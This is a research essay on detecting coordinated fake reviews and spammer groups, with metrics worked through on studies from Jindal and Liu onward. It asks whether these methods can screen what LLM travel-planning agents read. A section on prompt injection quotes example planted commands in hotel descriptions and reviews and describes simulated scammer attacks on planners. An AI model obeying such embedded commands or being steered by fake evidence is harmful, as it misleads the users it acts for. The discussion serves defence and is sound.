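# Detecting coordinated fake reviews, and whether the same methods can screen what AI planning agents read

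## Fake reviews, spammer groups and agents that read reviews

Opinion spam is the practice of posting reviews written to mislead readers about a product or service. Some fake reviews praise a product to raise its sales, and others attack a competitor's. Ferrara (2019), in *The History of Digital Spam*, dates the practice to about 2005 and attributes it to the growth of shopping sites such as Amazon and Alibaba. Jindal and Liu (2008), in *Opinion Spam and Analysis*, examined 5.8 million Amazon reviews and also counted as spam reviews that discuss only the brand and texts that are not reviews, such as advertisements. People can recognise these two types by reading them, but fake reviews are much harder to recognise. In its narrower sense, opinion spam means only fake reviews.

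Jindal and Liu wrote of spam that misleads "readers or opinion mining systems", so they already had software in mind as well as people. The software of 2008 counted and summarised opinions, whereas a planning agent is an AI system that gathers information with tools and then chooses or books options for a user. Such agents have begun to reach ordinary customers. Dent (2026) reports in *Lola is Booking.com's new AI travel agent* that Lola can book trips, concert tickets and restaurants. Corry (2026), in *Google confirms Agentic hotel booking testing as Booking Holdings consolidates B2B units*, reports a limited Google test of hotel booking for users in the United States. If an agent reads reviews before it books, a fake review can cost its user money even if the user never sees the review.

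### The review record

A review is more than its text. Jindal and Liu list eight parts in an Amazon record: the product, the reviewer's account, the star rating, the date, the title, the body, the number of readers who voted on the review and the number who found it helpful. Crawford, Khoshgoftaar and colleagues (2015), in *Survey of review spam detection using machine learning techniques*, print a small sample of such records, three of which concern the same product:

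| Review | Account | Product | Stars | Date and time | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 152 | 226 | 012345 | 1 | 8/5/2013, 09:24 | 9 |
| 153 | 789 | 012345 | 5 | 9/1/2015, 12:06 | 10 |
| 154 | 789 | 012345 | 5 | 9/1/2015, 12:07 | 7 |

The table omits the wording of the reviews, but it still shows that account 789 gave one product five stars twice, a minute apart. This is a behavioural signal, which is evidence from who posted what, when, with what rating and alongside whom. A text signal is evidence from the wording, such as a review that is empty praise or repeats another review nearly word for word. *Opinion Spam Detection*, the project page of Liu's research group at the University of Illinois at Chicago, adds a third kind of evidence, facts about the product such as its sales rank.

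Neither kind of signal proves anything alone. Jindal and Liu found many accounts that had submitted the same review of the same product more than once, but did not treat the repeats as spam, because a customer can produce them by clicking the submit button twice or correcting a mistake, as account 789 may have done.

A more basic weakness of text signals is that a careful spammer can write a review that looks like any innocent one. For this reason, Jindal and Liu could not reliably pick out the fakes when they read a large number of reviews. Other kinds of spam contain clearer signs that a filter can use. Junk email usually advertises something, and web spam stuffs a page with irrelevant words or links to raise its search ranking. Fake reviews seldom do either. Spammers try to sound like customers, whose own writing varies widely.

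An analyst can learn more from behavioural signals by examining many records together. Linking each account to the products it reviewed produces a network called the review graph, in which accounts that repeatedly review the same products are close to one another. This is most useful for detecting spammers who work together.

### Why groups do more harm

A spammer group is a set of reviewer accounts that post fake reviews together. *Spotting Fake Reviewer Groups in Consumer Reviews* (Mukherjee, Liu and Glance, 2012) defines the group by its accounts, whether one person runs them all, a different person runs each, or the group mixes the two. This definition is convenient because review sites often can't tell who runs an account.

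Part of the harm comes from inflated average ratings. If *n* genuine reviewers give a hotel an average of *r* stars and a group adds *m* five-star reviews, the new average is (*nr* + 5*m*) / (*n* + *m*). With four genuine reviews averaging 2.5 stars, one fake review raises the average to 3.0, which may not change anyone's mind. Six fake reviews raise it to 4.0. Six of the ten reviews are then fake, so a reader who ignores the stars and reads the text is still reading mostly what the group wrote.

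A few accounts used to be enough to outnumber a product's genuine reviewers. In the Amazon data that Jindal and Liu collected in 2006, half of the reviewed products had a single review and only 19% had five or more, so five accounts could have formed a majority on about 80% of them. Popular products now attract far more reviews, but every new listing still starts with none. Mukherjee, Liu and colleagues, who were the first to search for spammer groups, point out in *Detecting Group Review Spam* (2011) that a group does the most damage just after a product launches, and that in the worst case its members are the product's only reviewers.

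The rest of the harm comes from making fake reviews harder to detect. Thirty fake reviews from one account look suspicious, but if they are spread across ten accounts, with three reviews each, every account looks like an occasional shopper's. Such accounts are the norm, since 68% of the reviewers in Jindal and Liu's data had written only one review.

The 2012 paper describes a real case from Amazon. Three accounts named Big John, Cletus and Jake each reviewed the same three pieces of software, two music recorders and an aquarium screensaver. The nine reviews do not resemble one another, none sounds deceptive, and Amazon users had given five of them a perfect helpfulness score. Mukherjee and colleagues write that each reviewer appears genuine when considered alone. But comparing the accounts shows that all three gave every product five stars, posted within four days of each other in December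 2004, were among the first to review the products, and had reviewed nothing else by the time the researchers collected the data.

Shared products alone are weak evidence of coordination, since many people have reviewed an iPod, an iPhone and an iPad simply because they like Apple products. Researchers therefore distinguish a candidate group, a set of accounts that share enough reviewed products to be worth checking, from a spammer group, which has failed the check. The search is feasible because fake reviewing is a business. A single review earns little, so paid writers move together from product to product and the overlap accumulates. A group that forms to review one product and then disbands leaves little collective behaviour to find, and Mukherjee and colleagues concede that their approach is a poor fit for such groups. An attacker who wants to influence an agent's choice of one hotel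 may need only a group of this kind.

### How a planning agent books a hotel

Yao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your LLM-Based Multi-Agent a Reliable Real-World Planner?*, built a travel planner from several cooperating programs, each driven by a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind chatbots. Their design follows the sequence common to recent travel planners:

1. The planner parses the request, say a week in Paris from the first of June, and splits it into a hotel task and a flight task.
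2. It searches booking sites such as Expedia, Agoda and Airbnb and collects the addresses of promising pages.
3. It extracts a list of hotels from those pages, with prices and ratings.
4. It ranks the hotels by how well they suit the request and settles on a tentative choice.
5. It takes in new information about that hotel, such as reviews by past guests, and either confirms the choice or switches to another hotel.

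Yao and colleagues identify two stages at which fraud typically enters. The first is ranking, where an attacker can mix invented offers with real ones. In their test, the planner had to rank a shuffled list of four real and four fabricated options. The second is final confirmation, where fake guests can persuade the planner to abandon a good choice. To test this, the researchers had several simulated scammers comment in turn, each able to see the earlier comments, so that a complaint about the chosen hotel and a recommendation of a fabricated alternative came to look like a consensus.

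Opinion spam mainly affects the confirmation stage, but it can also affect the ranking. The star rating that the planner extracts in step 3 is an average over reviews, so a spammer group can move a hotel up the list before the planner reads any of the group's reviews. Inspecting the wording would not help at that point, because the planner has received only a number.

A screen is any step that removes, labels or down-weights content before the agent uses it. The review platform can screen first, since it has the accounts and posting times behind every review and can delete a fake before anybody reads it. A search index, the catalogue of pages that a search engine uses to answer queries, can also screen. It covers many sites at once and can demote a suspicious page, but it generally has only the reviewer information that each site publishes. The agent can screen last, using only the retrieved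 text, meaning the snippets, pages and reviews that a search or tool call returns, and often only a handful of those.

The developer of an agent usually controls only that last position and has to trust the other two. Sometimes the middle one is missing. Zendel, Levy and colleagues (2026) note in *Voluntary Servitude* that an AI browser takes in the whole page its user has open, with no retrieval step in between. A hotel page full of fake reviews then passes straight from the platform to the model. The agent can still consider whether reviewers who agree formed their opinions separately. Spammer groups fake this source independence, which means that two sources arrived at the same claim without a common author or copying.

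### False evidence and hidden instructions

Most work on protecting agents from hostile text concerns a different attack, prompt injection. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes this as placing instructions in external content to make the model do something its user did not request. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of a hotel description that includes the words "always book this hotel" and a product review that tells the model to ignore its previous instructions and recommend another product. An attacker may hide such a command from people by writing it in a small white font.

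A fake review gives an agent false evidence, such as a report that the rooms were filthy or that the hotel next door was wonderful, and the agent draws its own conclusion. The review contains no command, so an agent that acts on it is doing what its user asked, but with bad information. A rough test for distinguishing false evidence from a planted command is whether the text would also mislead a human customer. A story about filthy rooms would, while a line addressed to a language model would just look odd. Zendel and colleagues found that ordinary-looking fake reviews with no instructions in them can steer agents toward an attacker's listing.

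A good defence against commands can still let false evidence through. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose a design for a product recommender in which a separate, isolated model reads each review and may report only on fixed categories such as "good price" or "easy to use". A second step adds up the reports and recommends the best products. A command hidden in a review of one toaster can no longer affect how the system treats another toaster. The command can still earn its own toaster top marks in every category, but the paper accepts this because the reviewer could have achieved the same result by writing a glowing review. That seems reasonable for a single review, but forty glowing reviews from one spammer group would also get through, and the second step would count them as forty satisfied customers.

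The boundary between false stories and commands is less clear in practice. OpenAI reports that the most effective real-world attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people through plausible stories, more than crude attempts to override the model's instructions. A single page can also contain both a false story and a command. But a filter that looks for commands won't catch a well-written fake review that contains none, so detecting opinion spam requires other evidence.

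### Measuring a detector

Zendel and colleagues happen to supply figures for a worked example. They ran their fake reviews, along with genuine ones, through Lakera Guard, a commercial detector of prompt injection. It flagged 22% of the fakes and 8% of the genuine reviews. (The same product flagged 84% of reviews that did carry commands, which is the job it was built for.) In their experiments a quarter of the reviews on each page were fake, so a collection of 1,000 reviews in that proportion would come out as follows:

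| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| 250 fake reviews | 55 | 195 |
| 750 genuine reviews | 60 | 690 |

Recall is the share of fake reviews that the detector catches, here 55 out of 250, or 22%. The false positive rate is the share of genuine reviews that it wrongly flags, here 60 out of 750, or 8%. Precision is the share of flagged reviews that are fake. The detector flagged 115 reviews, 55 of them fake, so its precision is 48%. A site that deleted every flagged review would remove more genuine reviews than fake ones.

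Precision depends heavily on how common fakes are. If only 50 of the 1,000 reviews were fake, the same detector would catch 11 of them and wrongly flag 76 of the 950 genuine ones, and its precision would fall to 13%. A detector that does well on a test set with equal numbers of fake and genuine reviews can therefore have low precision on a real site if fakes are rarer there. A detector can also have a low false positive rate simply because it flags very little. The other detector in the experiment, a classifier from the company ProtectAI, flagged none of the reviews, genuine or fake.

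Many detectors give each item a score and leave the user to choose the cut-off for flagging. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises a detector's performance across all cut-offs. It equals the chance that the detector scores a random fake above a random genuine item. Suppose three fakes score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and four genuine reviews score 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. The fake scores higher in nine of the twelve possible pairs of a fake and a genuine review, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. Treating Lakera Guard's verdicts as scores of 1 and 0, with ties counted as half, gives 0.57, barely better than guessing. AUROC does not depend on how rare fakes are, so a detector with a high AUROC can still have poor precision.

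Calculating any of these figures requires knowing which items are fake, and nobody knows that for certain about reviews from a real site. The figures also depend on whether the detector is judging reviews, accounts or groups, so a precision of 90% for groups does not mean 90% for reviews.

For an agent, another measure is the attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the agent recommends what the manipulator wanted. High recall does not guarantee a low attack success rate. A screen that removes nine out of ten fake reviews has a recall of 90%, but the attack still succeeds if the remaining review is enough to make the agent reject the better hotel.

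## Classifying reviews by their wording

The most direct way to look for fake reviews is to train a program, called a text classifier, on examples of fake and genuine ones so that it can tell them apart by their words. This requires no account histories or posting times, so in principle an agent could do it using only the reviews it has retrieved. Getting correctly labeled examples is the hard part. A classifier can only reproduce the distinction in its training labels, and in this field the labels have often marked something other than whether a review is honest.

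### From word counts to a score

A classifier works on numbers, so the first step is to turn each review into a list of n-gram counts. An n-gram is a run of *n* consecutive words. "The bathroom was small" contains four single words (unigrams) and three pairs (bigrams): "the bathroom", "bathroom was" and "was small". The list records how often each n-gram occurs, but not where. Bigrams keep some of the context that single words lose, such as the difference between "not clean" and "very clean".

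A linear classifier multiplies the count of each n-gram by a weight and adds up the products. The score of a review is *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*, where the *x*s are the counts, the *w*s are the weights and *b* is a constant. Suppose a positive score means genuine and a negative score means fake. Suppose also that "bathroom" has a weight of +0.6, "luxury" −0.5 and "husband" −0.4, and that *b* and all other weights are zero. A review that uses each of the three words once scores −0.3, so the classifier labels it fake. A second mention of "bathroom" would raise the score to +0.3 and change the label to genuine.

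The common methods differ in how they set the weights during training. A support vector machine (SVM) uses the weights that leave the widest gap between the two groups of labelled reviews. Logistic regression turns the score into a probability, which lets a site give a doubtful review less influence instead of deleting it. Naive Bayes estimates how likely the review's words would be among genuine reviews and among fakes, and picks the more likely group.

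### Copied reviews as labels

Jindal and Liu could not label fake reviews by reading them, so in 2008 they used duplicate reviews as their examples of fakes. They compared pairs of Amazon reviews by dividing the number of bigrams the two shared by the number that appeared in either, and called a pair duplicates if the result was at least 90%. They excluded repeats by the same account on the same product, which they thought could be innocent, and treated the remaining 55,319 duplicates as fake. In about 92% of these, the same account had posted the same text on different products.

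They then trained a logistic regression on reviews of manufactured goods such as electronics, with 4,488 duplicates as the fakes and 218,514 other reviews as the genuine class. It reached an AUROC of 0.78. Besides the text, the model used the reviewer's rating habits, the product's price and sales rank, and readers' helpfulness votes, although the result is sometimes cited as an early one for text classification. With text features alone, the AUROC was 0.63. Those features were cruder than n-grams: the share of positive and negative words, mentions of the brand, capital letters, numerals, and similarity to the official product description. The same text features reached 0.90 on types of spam that people can easily recognise, such as advertisements.

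The label in this experiment measures copying, so a spammer who writes every review afresh is labeled genuine, and a customer who pastes one honest paragraph under two different televisions is labeled a spammer. Jindal and Liu knew about this problem and tried to address it. They reasoned that a harmful fake has to depart from a product's average rating, so a useful model should rank such outliers as suspicious even when they weren't copied.

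The results were mixed. Some reviewers had rated several products of one brand, all well below average. The model placed 44% of their reviews in the most suspicious tenth of its ranking, compared with the 10% expected by chance. But it ranked reviews that rated a product far above its average as less suspicious than a random review. Jindal and Liu concluded that spammers rarely wrote such reviews. It seems at least as likely that a model trained on copied reviews is bad at detecting paid praise, the kind of fake a hotel would buy for itself.

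### Fakes written to order

Ott, Choi and colleagues (2011), in *Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination*, commissioned fake reviews so that they would know which reviews were fake. Through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, they paid 400 people in the United States a dollar each to write one review. They asked the workers to imagine that they worked in a hotel's marketing department and that their boss wanted a realistic, positive review that seemed to come from a customer. Together, the workers wrote 20 reviews for each of 20 popular Chicago hotels.

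The researchers drew the genuine class from 6,977 TripAdvisor reviews of the same hotels. They removed reviews that were below five stars, not in English or very short, and all 1,607 by first-time reviewers, who seemed more likely to be spammers. They then picked 400 reviews of similar length to the fakes from the 2,124 that remained.

Three student volunteers judged 160 of the 800 reviews. The best was right 62% of the time, and the other two did no better than guessing by the usual statistical test. All three leaned towards trusting what they read, and one called fewer than 12% of the reviews fake when half of them were. The classifiers did far better on the full set:

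| What the classifier used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Parts of speech (share of nouns, verbs and so on) | 73.0% |
| 80 psychological and linguistic word categories | 76.8% |
| Single words | 88.4% |
| Single words and bigrams | 89.6% |
| Single words, bigrams and the 80 categories | 89.8% |

All five rows come from linear SVMs. The last gain is too small to mean anything, so the accuracy comes from plain word counts. Ott and colleagues tested each classifier only on hotels absent from its training data, so it could not have scored well by memorising facts about particular hotels.

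The weights give some idea of why it worked. Words such as "bathroom", "small", "floor" and "location" pointed to a genuine review, while "husband", "vacation", "business" and "luxury" pointed to a fake. Somebody who has never seen the room can say little about its layout, so they write about the trip instead. The fakes also used "I" and "my" more often, although earlier research on deception had found that liars avoid the first person. Ott and colleagues suggest that the people writing the fakes were trying to sound as if they had been there.

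The classifier may not have learned to recognise lying. The fake reviews came from crowd workers, who were paid a dollar to invent a hotel stay and had at most half an hour to do it. The reviews treated as honest came from people with a history of posting on TripAdvisor. The two groups therefore differed in who they were and how much practice they had at writing reviews, as well as in whether they were telling the truth. The researchers also had no proof that the TripAdvisor reviews were honest. They chose popular hotels partly because a fake review changes little there and is less worth buying.

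### Testing on fakes from a real site

Whether commissioned fakes resemble real ones is an empirical question, and Fornaciari, Cagnina and colleagues (2020), in *Fake opinion detection*, found an unusual way to answer it. Press reports and confessions had exposed a number of Amazon book reviews as false. This gave the researchers 776 fakes from a real site, which they matched with 776 reviews that they had good reason to believe genuine. They then paid crowd workers to write fake reviews of the same books and trained classifiers on different mixtures, always testing on the real Amazon reviews:

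| Fakes used in training, alongside genuine reviews | Accuracy on real reviews |
|---|---|
| Real fakes | 89.6% |
| Commissioned fakes about the books that had attracted real fakes | 75.8% |
| Commissioned fakes about the books that had genuine reviews | 50.8% |

The drop from the first row to the second is to be expected if commissioned fakes are an imperfect substitute for real ones. The third row is more worrying, because accuracy fell to chance when the classifier could no longer score well by recognising the book. It could do so in the second row, where the fakes in training and testing were about the same books. The 89.6% in the first row probably partly reflects the same effect, because in this collection the real fakes and the genuine reviews are about different books.

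Fornaciari and colleagues also trained a classifier to separate the commissioned fakes from real fakes about the same books. It was right 86% of the time, so the two kinds are not interchangeable.

The objection about topic does not apply to Ott and colleagues' result, since each of their hotels had equal numbers of fake and genuine reviews. The objection about who wrote the fakes still does, because 89.6% accuracy on crowd workers' fakes is weak evidence of how well the same classifier would detect reviews by people who fake them for a living. Text classifiers also lose much of their accuracy on reviews from Yelp.

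### From word counts to language models

An n-gram classifier treats "tiny bathroom" and "cramped washroom" as unrelated because they share no words. A language model such as BERT, which Google released in 2018, can capture their similarity. It was trained on a large amount of text and can turn a review into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. A developer can feed the embedding to a simple classifier in place of the word counts, or fine-tune the language model, which means continuing its training on labelled reviews so that its embeddings capture whatever separates the two classes.

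Whatever the model, the labels decide what it detects, and a more powerful model may only be better at finding an accidental difference between the classes. The proportion of fake reviews in the data also affects measured precision. *Fact or Factitious?* (2020), which compared the older linear methods with neural networks, used 78,346 reviews of each class and left another 451,906 unused to balance the classes. If fakes are rarer on real sites, a classifier's precision would be lower there than in this test.

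Large sites do use fine-tuned text models, but seldom alone. In *JARVIS*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) describe the system in production at the Chinese retailer JD.com, which combines a BERT-based text classifier with a model that works on a graph of risk signals. On a test collection drawn from 300,000 reviews, the combination had a precision of 95% and a recall of 83%. They give no separate figure for the text classifier, so its contribution is unknown, but they warn that skilful rewriting easily defeats models that judge one review at a time.

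### Can anyone recognise an AI-written review?

Spammers can now reword reviews cheaply with large language models, so they no longer need to pay 400 people a dollar each and have no reason to post the same paragraph twice. As a result, many researchers now try to determine whether a person wrote the review, rather than whether the reviewer had stayed at the hotel, as Ott and colleagues did.

Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, tested people and chatbots on the second question. They studied how Amazon reviewers write, including the length of their reviews and their punctuation, slang and spelling mistakes. They then prompted ChatGPT o1 to imitate these habits in 25 reviews of home and kitchen products, with about five mistakes in every ten reviews. They mixed these with 25 randomly chosen Amazon reviews and asked 288 adults in the United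 Kingdom to mark each of the 50 as human-written or AI-generated.

The participants were right 50.8% of the time. They flagged 36% of the AI-written reviews and 34% of the human ones as AI-written, so their verdicts barely distinguished the two. Their average confidence was 67 out of 100, and the more confident participants were no more accurate. Enthusiasm made people suspicious, so they caught more of the glowing AI-written reviews but also flagged more of the glowing human ones.

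Seven leading chatbots from March 2025 did the same task three times per review, with accuracy ranging from 36% to 50%. Grok-3 called every review real and scored 50% because half of them were. ChatGPT o1, which had written the fakes, identified only one of them, and in only one of its three attempts. As a group, the chatbots were more likely to judge longer reviews real, so a spammer could improve a fake's chances of passing by making it longer.

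Meng and colleagues offer thin evidence that machines cannot detect fake reviews, though their subtitle calls such reviews "indistinguishable to humans and machines". They tested only 25 fakes from one model, using prompted general-purpose chatbots that are all now well over a year old. More importantly, they did not test any detector trained for the job.

In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested AI-text detectors on material that included Amazon and restaurant reviews, and some performed very well. They compared three commercial products, GPTZero, Originality and Pangram, with an open-source detector built on the language model RoBERTa. According to the news site The Decoder, Pangram's error rates on short texts were generally below 1%, both for human writing flagged as AI and for AI writing missed. The worst exception was a 2% miss rate on restaurant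 reviews written by Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Open-source tools, however, flagged up to 78% of human text as AI-written, according to a BFI research brief of the same title (2025) on the study.

At least one product could distinguish AI-written reviews in 2025, but detection tends to be harder for short texts. Chicago Booth, the business school at the University of Chicago, gives the length of the reviews in the study as 80 to 130 words, with a separate category for passages under 50. The 1,000 Amazon reviews that Meng and colleagues examined averaged 30 words, and only a tenth ran beyond 60. Most real reviews of household goods would therefore fall into or near the under-50 category. The Decoder also notes that GPTZero and Originality struggled with very short samples and that "humanizer" tools, which reword AI text to disguise its origin, could fool them.

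Detectors built specifically for reviews are also limited by their training data. Agrahari, Kumar and Sanasam (2025) point out in *Can You Really Trust That Review?* that most training collections cover only one or a few kinds of product and a handful of language models, and that detectors trained on them work poorly on others. A spammer may therefore evade a detector by switching models, which can be done in an afternoon.

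### A near-perfect score, and what it measures

The most impressive figures for catching fake reviews in the age of language models come from a system called FraudSquad. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting LLM-Generated Spam Reviews*, built it to use the wording of a review together with its connections to other reviews. It works as follows:

1. Each review becomes a point in a network. The system links two reviews if the same account wrote both, or if they concern the same product and either share a star rating or appeared in the same month.
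2. BERT turns the text of each review into an embedding.
3. Two further layers blend each review's embedding with those of its neighbours, giving more influence to the neighbours that resemble it most.
4. A final classifier converts the blended embedding into a probability of spam.

No public collection of AI-written spam existed to test it on, so the researchers made three. They used 86,758 Amazon reviews from 2022 as the genuine class and picked 500 products with low ratings and few reviews. Each of three language models wrote five positive reviews per product, based on the official description and the product's first genuine review. The researchers then simulated a spammer who had taken over existing accounts. Each of these accounts posted two of the new reviews, with five stars, within five days of the product's first genuine review.

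Liu and colleagues also tested FraudSquad on two collections of spam written by people. One consists of Yelp hotel reviews labeled by Yelp's own filter. The other comes from a Chinese question-and-answer site where paid crowds posted promotional answers in 2015.

| Test data | Who wrote the spam | AUROC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, three versions | AI | above 0.999 | 89–92% | 96–99% |
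| Yelp hotels | People | 0.70 | 34% | 38% |
| Chinese questions and answers | People | 0.99 | 99.9% | 88% |

The Amazon results are close to perfect, and precision was near its maximum, because the system had to flag 3% of the reviews when only 2.8% were spam. But these collections label every AI-written review as spam and every other review as genuine. The reviews labelled genuine date from 2022, and ChatGPT appeared only at the end of November that year, so hardly any of their writers can have used it. Any fake reviews that people posted on Amazon in 2022 are also labelled genuine. A detector can therefore get a near-perfect score here by recognising machine prose, or the posting pattern that the researchers planted, without being able to tell an honest review from a dishonest one.

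One of the systems Liu and colleagues used for comparison was a simple neural network that read only the text, so its results reflect the wording alone. Its AUROC was 0.94 to 0.97 on the AI-written spam, but on the human-written spam it was 0.56 for Yelp and 0.59 for the Chinese site, not far from guessing. Some of this difference may come from the amount of training data. The researchers trained on 1% of each collection (0.1% for the Chinese one), which was almost 900 reviews for Amazon and fewer than 60 for Yelp. Even so, the pattern is what one would expect if the network had learned to spot machine authorship.

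FraudSquad's success on the Chinese data is evidence that it can catch spam written by people. Liu and colleagues attribute this success to the clear behavioural patterns those campaigns left, and adding the network of connections improved results most on the two human-written collections. This is stronger evidence for using behavioural signals than for using text. Lu and colleagues, who built a competing system, later trained and tested FraudSquad on JD.com's reviews, using different language models. It had a precision of 69% and a recall of 60%, well short of the system JD.com already used.

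### Honest machines and dishonest people

Liu and colleagues define spam as the coordinated posting of AI-written reviews through controlled accounts, and they say explicitly that not every AI-written review is spam. The definition is sensible, but their Amazon data contain no honest AI-written reviews, so a detector trained on that data cannot learn to distinguish them from spam.

Some honest reviewers surely use AI, and Meng and colleagues acknowledge that consumers may use it to describe their real experiences more clearly. A guest who speaks little English might dictate a few true complaints about a hotel and ask a chatbot to turn them into a paragraph. Epoch AI, a research group that has compared the three commercial detectors, notes that Pangram and GPTZero can label a document "Mixed" if it seems to be part human and part AI. But a spammer who touches up a chatbot's draft would get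 the same label as the guest.

It is just as easy to make the opposite error and assume that a review written by a person is genuine. People wrote all 400 of the fakes that Ott and colleagues bought, as well as the promotional spam on the Chinese site, so a perfect detector of AI text would have passed them all. Some of the "real" reviews in AI-detection studies may also be fake. Meng and colleagues cite a British government study which found that at least one in ten product reviews on third-party shopping platforms was probably fake. At that rate, two or three of their 25 "real" reviews would have been fake, and a participant who correctly called one of them fake would have lost a point.

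Suppose that 100 of 1,000 reviews are fake, and that AI wrote 60 of the fakes and helped with 180 of the 900 honest reviews. A detector that identifies AI use perfectly would flag 240 reviews, of which 60 are fake. Its recall for fakes would be 60% and its precision 25%. If half of the honest reviewers used AI, precision would fall to about 12%, even though the detector still identified AI use perfectly. A site that deleted every flagged review would then lose more than seven honest reviews for every fake it removed.

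Better detectors of AI text cannot fix this, because whether a review is fake depends on facts outside it, mainly whether the writer stayed at the hotel and who paid for the review. The wording helps only if it carries some trace of those facts. The best candidate so far is the lack of concrete detail about the room, which Ott and colleagues found in reviews by people who had never been in it. Their crowd workers had only the hotel's name and website to go on. But the spammer that Liu and colleagues simulated gave the language model a genuine customer's review to work from, and a fake produced that way can include details from the real guest's review, such as the small bathroom.

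## Signals from individual reviewer behaviour

A spammer can copy a detail from a real guest's review, such as the small bathroom, but must still post the fake from an account, on a particular date, with a star rating. Rewriting the text does not change any of these. If the same account posts several fakes, its history may show habits that ordinary customers seldom have.

### The main signals

Most of the standard definitions come from two papers by overlapping teams. Mukherjee, Kumar and colleagues, in *Spotting Opinion Spammers using Behavioral Footprints*, defined nine signals for Amazon reviewers. Mukherjee, Venkataraman and colleagues (2013), in *What Yelp Fake Review Filter Might Be Doing?*, used a shorter list on Yelp that included the share of positive ratings. The main signals all run from 0 to 1:

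| Signal | How to compute it |
|---|---|
| Reviews per day | The account's busiest day, divided by the busiest day of any account in the data |
| Positive ratings | Share of the account's reviews that give four or five stars |
| Deviation | Gap between a rating and the average of everyone else's ratings of the product, divided by 4 |
| Burst | 1 − (days between the account's first and last review) / 28, or 0 if the gap exceeds 28 days |
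| Early posting | 1 − (months from the product's launch to the review) / 7, or 0 after seven months |
| First reviews | Share of the account's reviews that were the first for their product |
| Self-similarity | Highest cosine similarity between any two of the account's reviews |

Cosine similarity compares the word counts of two texts. It is 0 if they have no words in common and 1 if they use the same words in the same proportions.

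Suppose an account posts five reviews over four days, three of them on one day. The busiest account in the Amazon data posted 21 reviews in a day, so this account's score for reviews per day is 3/21, or 0.14. Its burst score is 1 − 4/28, or 0.86. If it gives five stars to a product that other reviewers rate 2.0 on average, its deviation is 3/4, or 0.75. The Amazon paper treats a deviation above 0.63, or about two and a half stars, as suspicious.

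The burst score stands in for account age, but the two can differ. An account opened five years ago and used for only one weekend still has a high burst score. A spammer who takes over an account with one honest review from years ago gets a burst score of 0, no matter how quickly they post the fake reviews.

Every signal also has innocent explanations. A tourist may post all their holiday reviews on the flight home, and enthusiasts like to be first to review a new gadget. In the Amazon data, first reviews made up 36% of likely spammers' reviews and 29% of everyone else's, so being first is weak evidence on its own.

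### The Yelp filter study

Yelp hides reviews that its software flags as suspect but lets visitors read them on a separate page, which gave Mukherjee and colleagues thousands of labels from a working commercial system. They collected reviews of 85 hotels and 130 restaurants in the Chicago area. Yelp had filtered 802 of the 5,678 hotel reviews and 8,368 of the 58,517 restaurant reviews. They treated the filtered reviews as fake and trained linear SVMs on equal numbers of filtered and unfiltered ones. To measure behaviour, they scored each review on five features of its author's history: reviews per day, positive ratings, deviation, self-similarity and average review length.

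| What the classifier used | Accuracy, hotels | Accuracy, restaurants |
|---|---|---|
| Single words | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Single words and bigrams | 64.4% | 67.8% |
| Behaviour | 83.2% | 82.8% |
| Behaviour, single words and bigrams | 84.8% | 86.1% |

Behavioural features alone reached about 83% accuracy, about 15 percentage points better than wording alone. The 86% accuracy that is attributed to behavioural features in the paper's conclusion is for behaviour and wording together.

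The text result was surprising because n-grams had done so well on the hotel reviews that Ott and colleagues commissioned. To check their own software, the researchers ran it on those reviews and got 88.8% accuracy. They then copied the earlier set-up as closely as they could, using only four- and five-star Yelp reviews of popular Chicago hotels, and got at most 67.6%. When they trained on the commissioned fakes and tested on Yelp's filtered reviews, accuracy was between 52% and 55%, little better than chance.

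In a test that removed one behavioural score at a time, accuracy fell most without average review length, by about five points for hotels and four for restaurants. Removing the share of positive ratings caused the next largest drop. Removing deviation from the average lowered accuracy by less than one point, although some detectors rely on that score alone.

### Why the wording gave so little away

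Mukherjee and colleagues tried to explain the drop by comparing word frequencies in the two classes. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(F‖N) = Σ F(*w*) log₂(F(*w*)/N(*w*)), where F(*w*) is word *w*'s share of all words in the fake or filtered reviews and N(*w*) is its share in the others. The sum is large if the fakes often use words that are rare elsewhere. Swapping F and N measures how much genuine reviews use words that are rare in fakes.

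| Data | KL(F‖N) | KL(N‖F) |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioned hotel fakes | 1.01 | 1.10 |
| Yelp hotels | 2.23 | 0.39 |
| Yelp restaurants | 1.23 | 0.20 |

For the commissioned fakes, the two directions are about equal, so each class contained words that were more common in it than in the other, and a classifier could use both sets. For the Yelp reviews, the two directions are unequal. Filtered reviews contained most of the ordinary vocabulary but overused a small number of words, and 200 words accounted for at least 70% of the difference between the two directions. For hotels, these included "us", "price", "stay", "nice" and "comfort". The researchers concluded that Yelp's spammers knew how a real review sounds but tried too hard. Since a given fake may contain none of the overused words, an n-gram classifier often has no evidence to separate it from a real review.

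Some of the numbers behind this explanation are hard to believe. By the paper's figures, "stay" makes up about 2,800 of every million words in filtered hotel reviews but only six of every million in unfiltered ones. Ordinary guests surely use the word more often than that when reviewing a hotel, so the estimates of word frequency may be wrong. The classifiers' accuracy doesn't depend on those estimates, so it is better evidence that wording helps little on Yelp.

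### From balanced tests to the natural share

Yelp had filtered about 14% of the reviews, but filtered reviews made up 50% of the data used for the classifiers in the accuracy table above. When Mukherjee and colleagues kept the natural share of filtered reviews, the text classifier's F1 score fell from around 70% to 31.9% for hotels and 32.2% for restaurants. F1 combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), and is low if either is low.

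They give no such figure for behaviour, but it is possible to estimate one. The balanced results imply how often each classifier catches a filtered restaurant review and how often it wrongly flags an unfiltered one. If those rates stayed the same, 1,000 restaurant reviews in the natural proportion would come out roughly like this:

| Classifier | Caught, of 143 filtered | Flagged, of 857 unfiltered | Precision | F1 |
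|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single words and bigrams | 113 | 374 | 23% | 36% |
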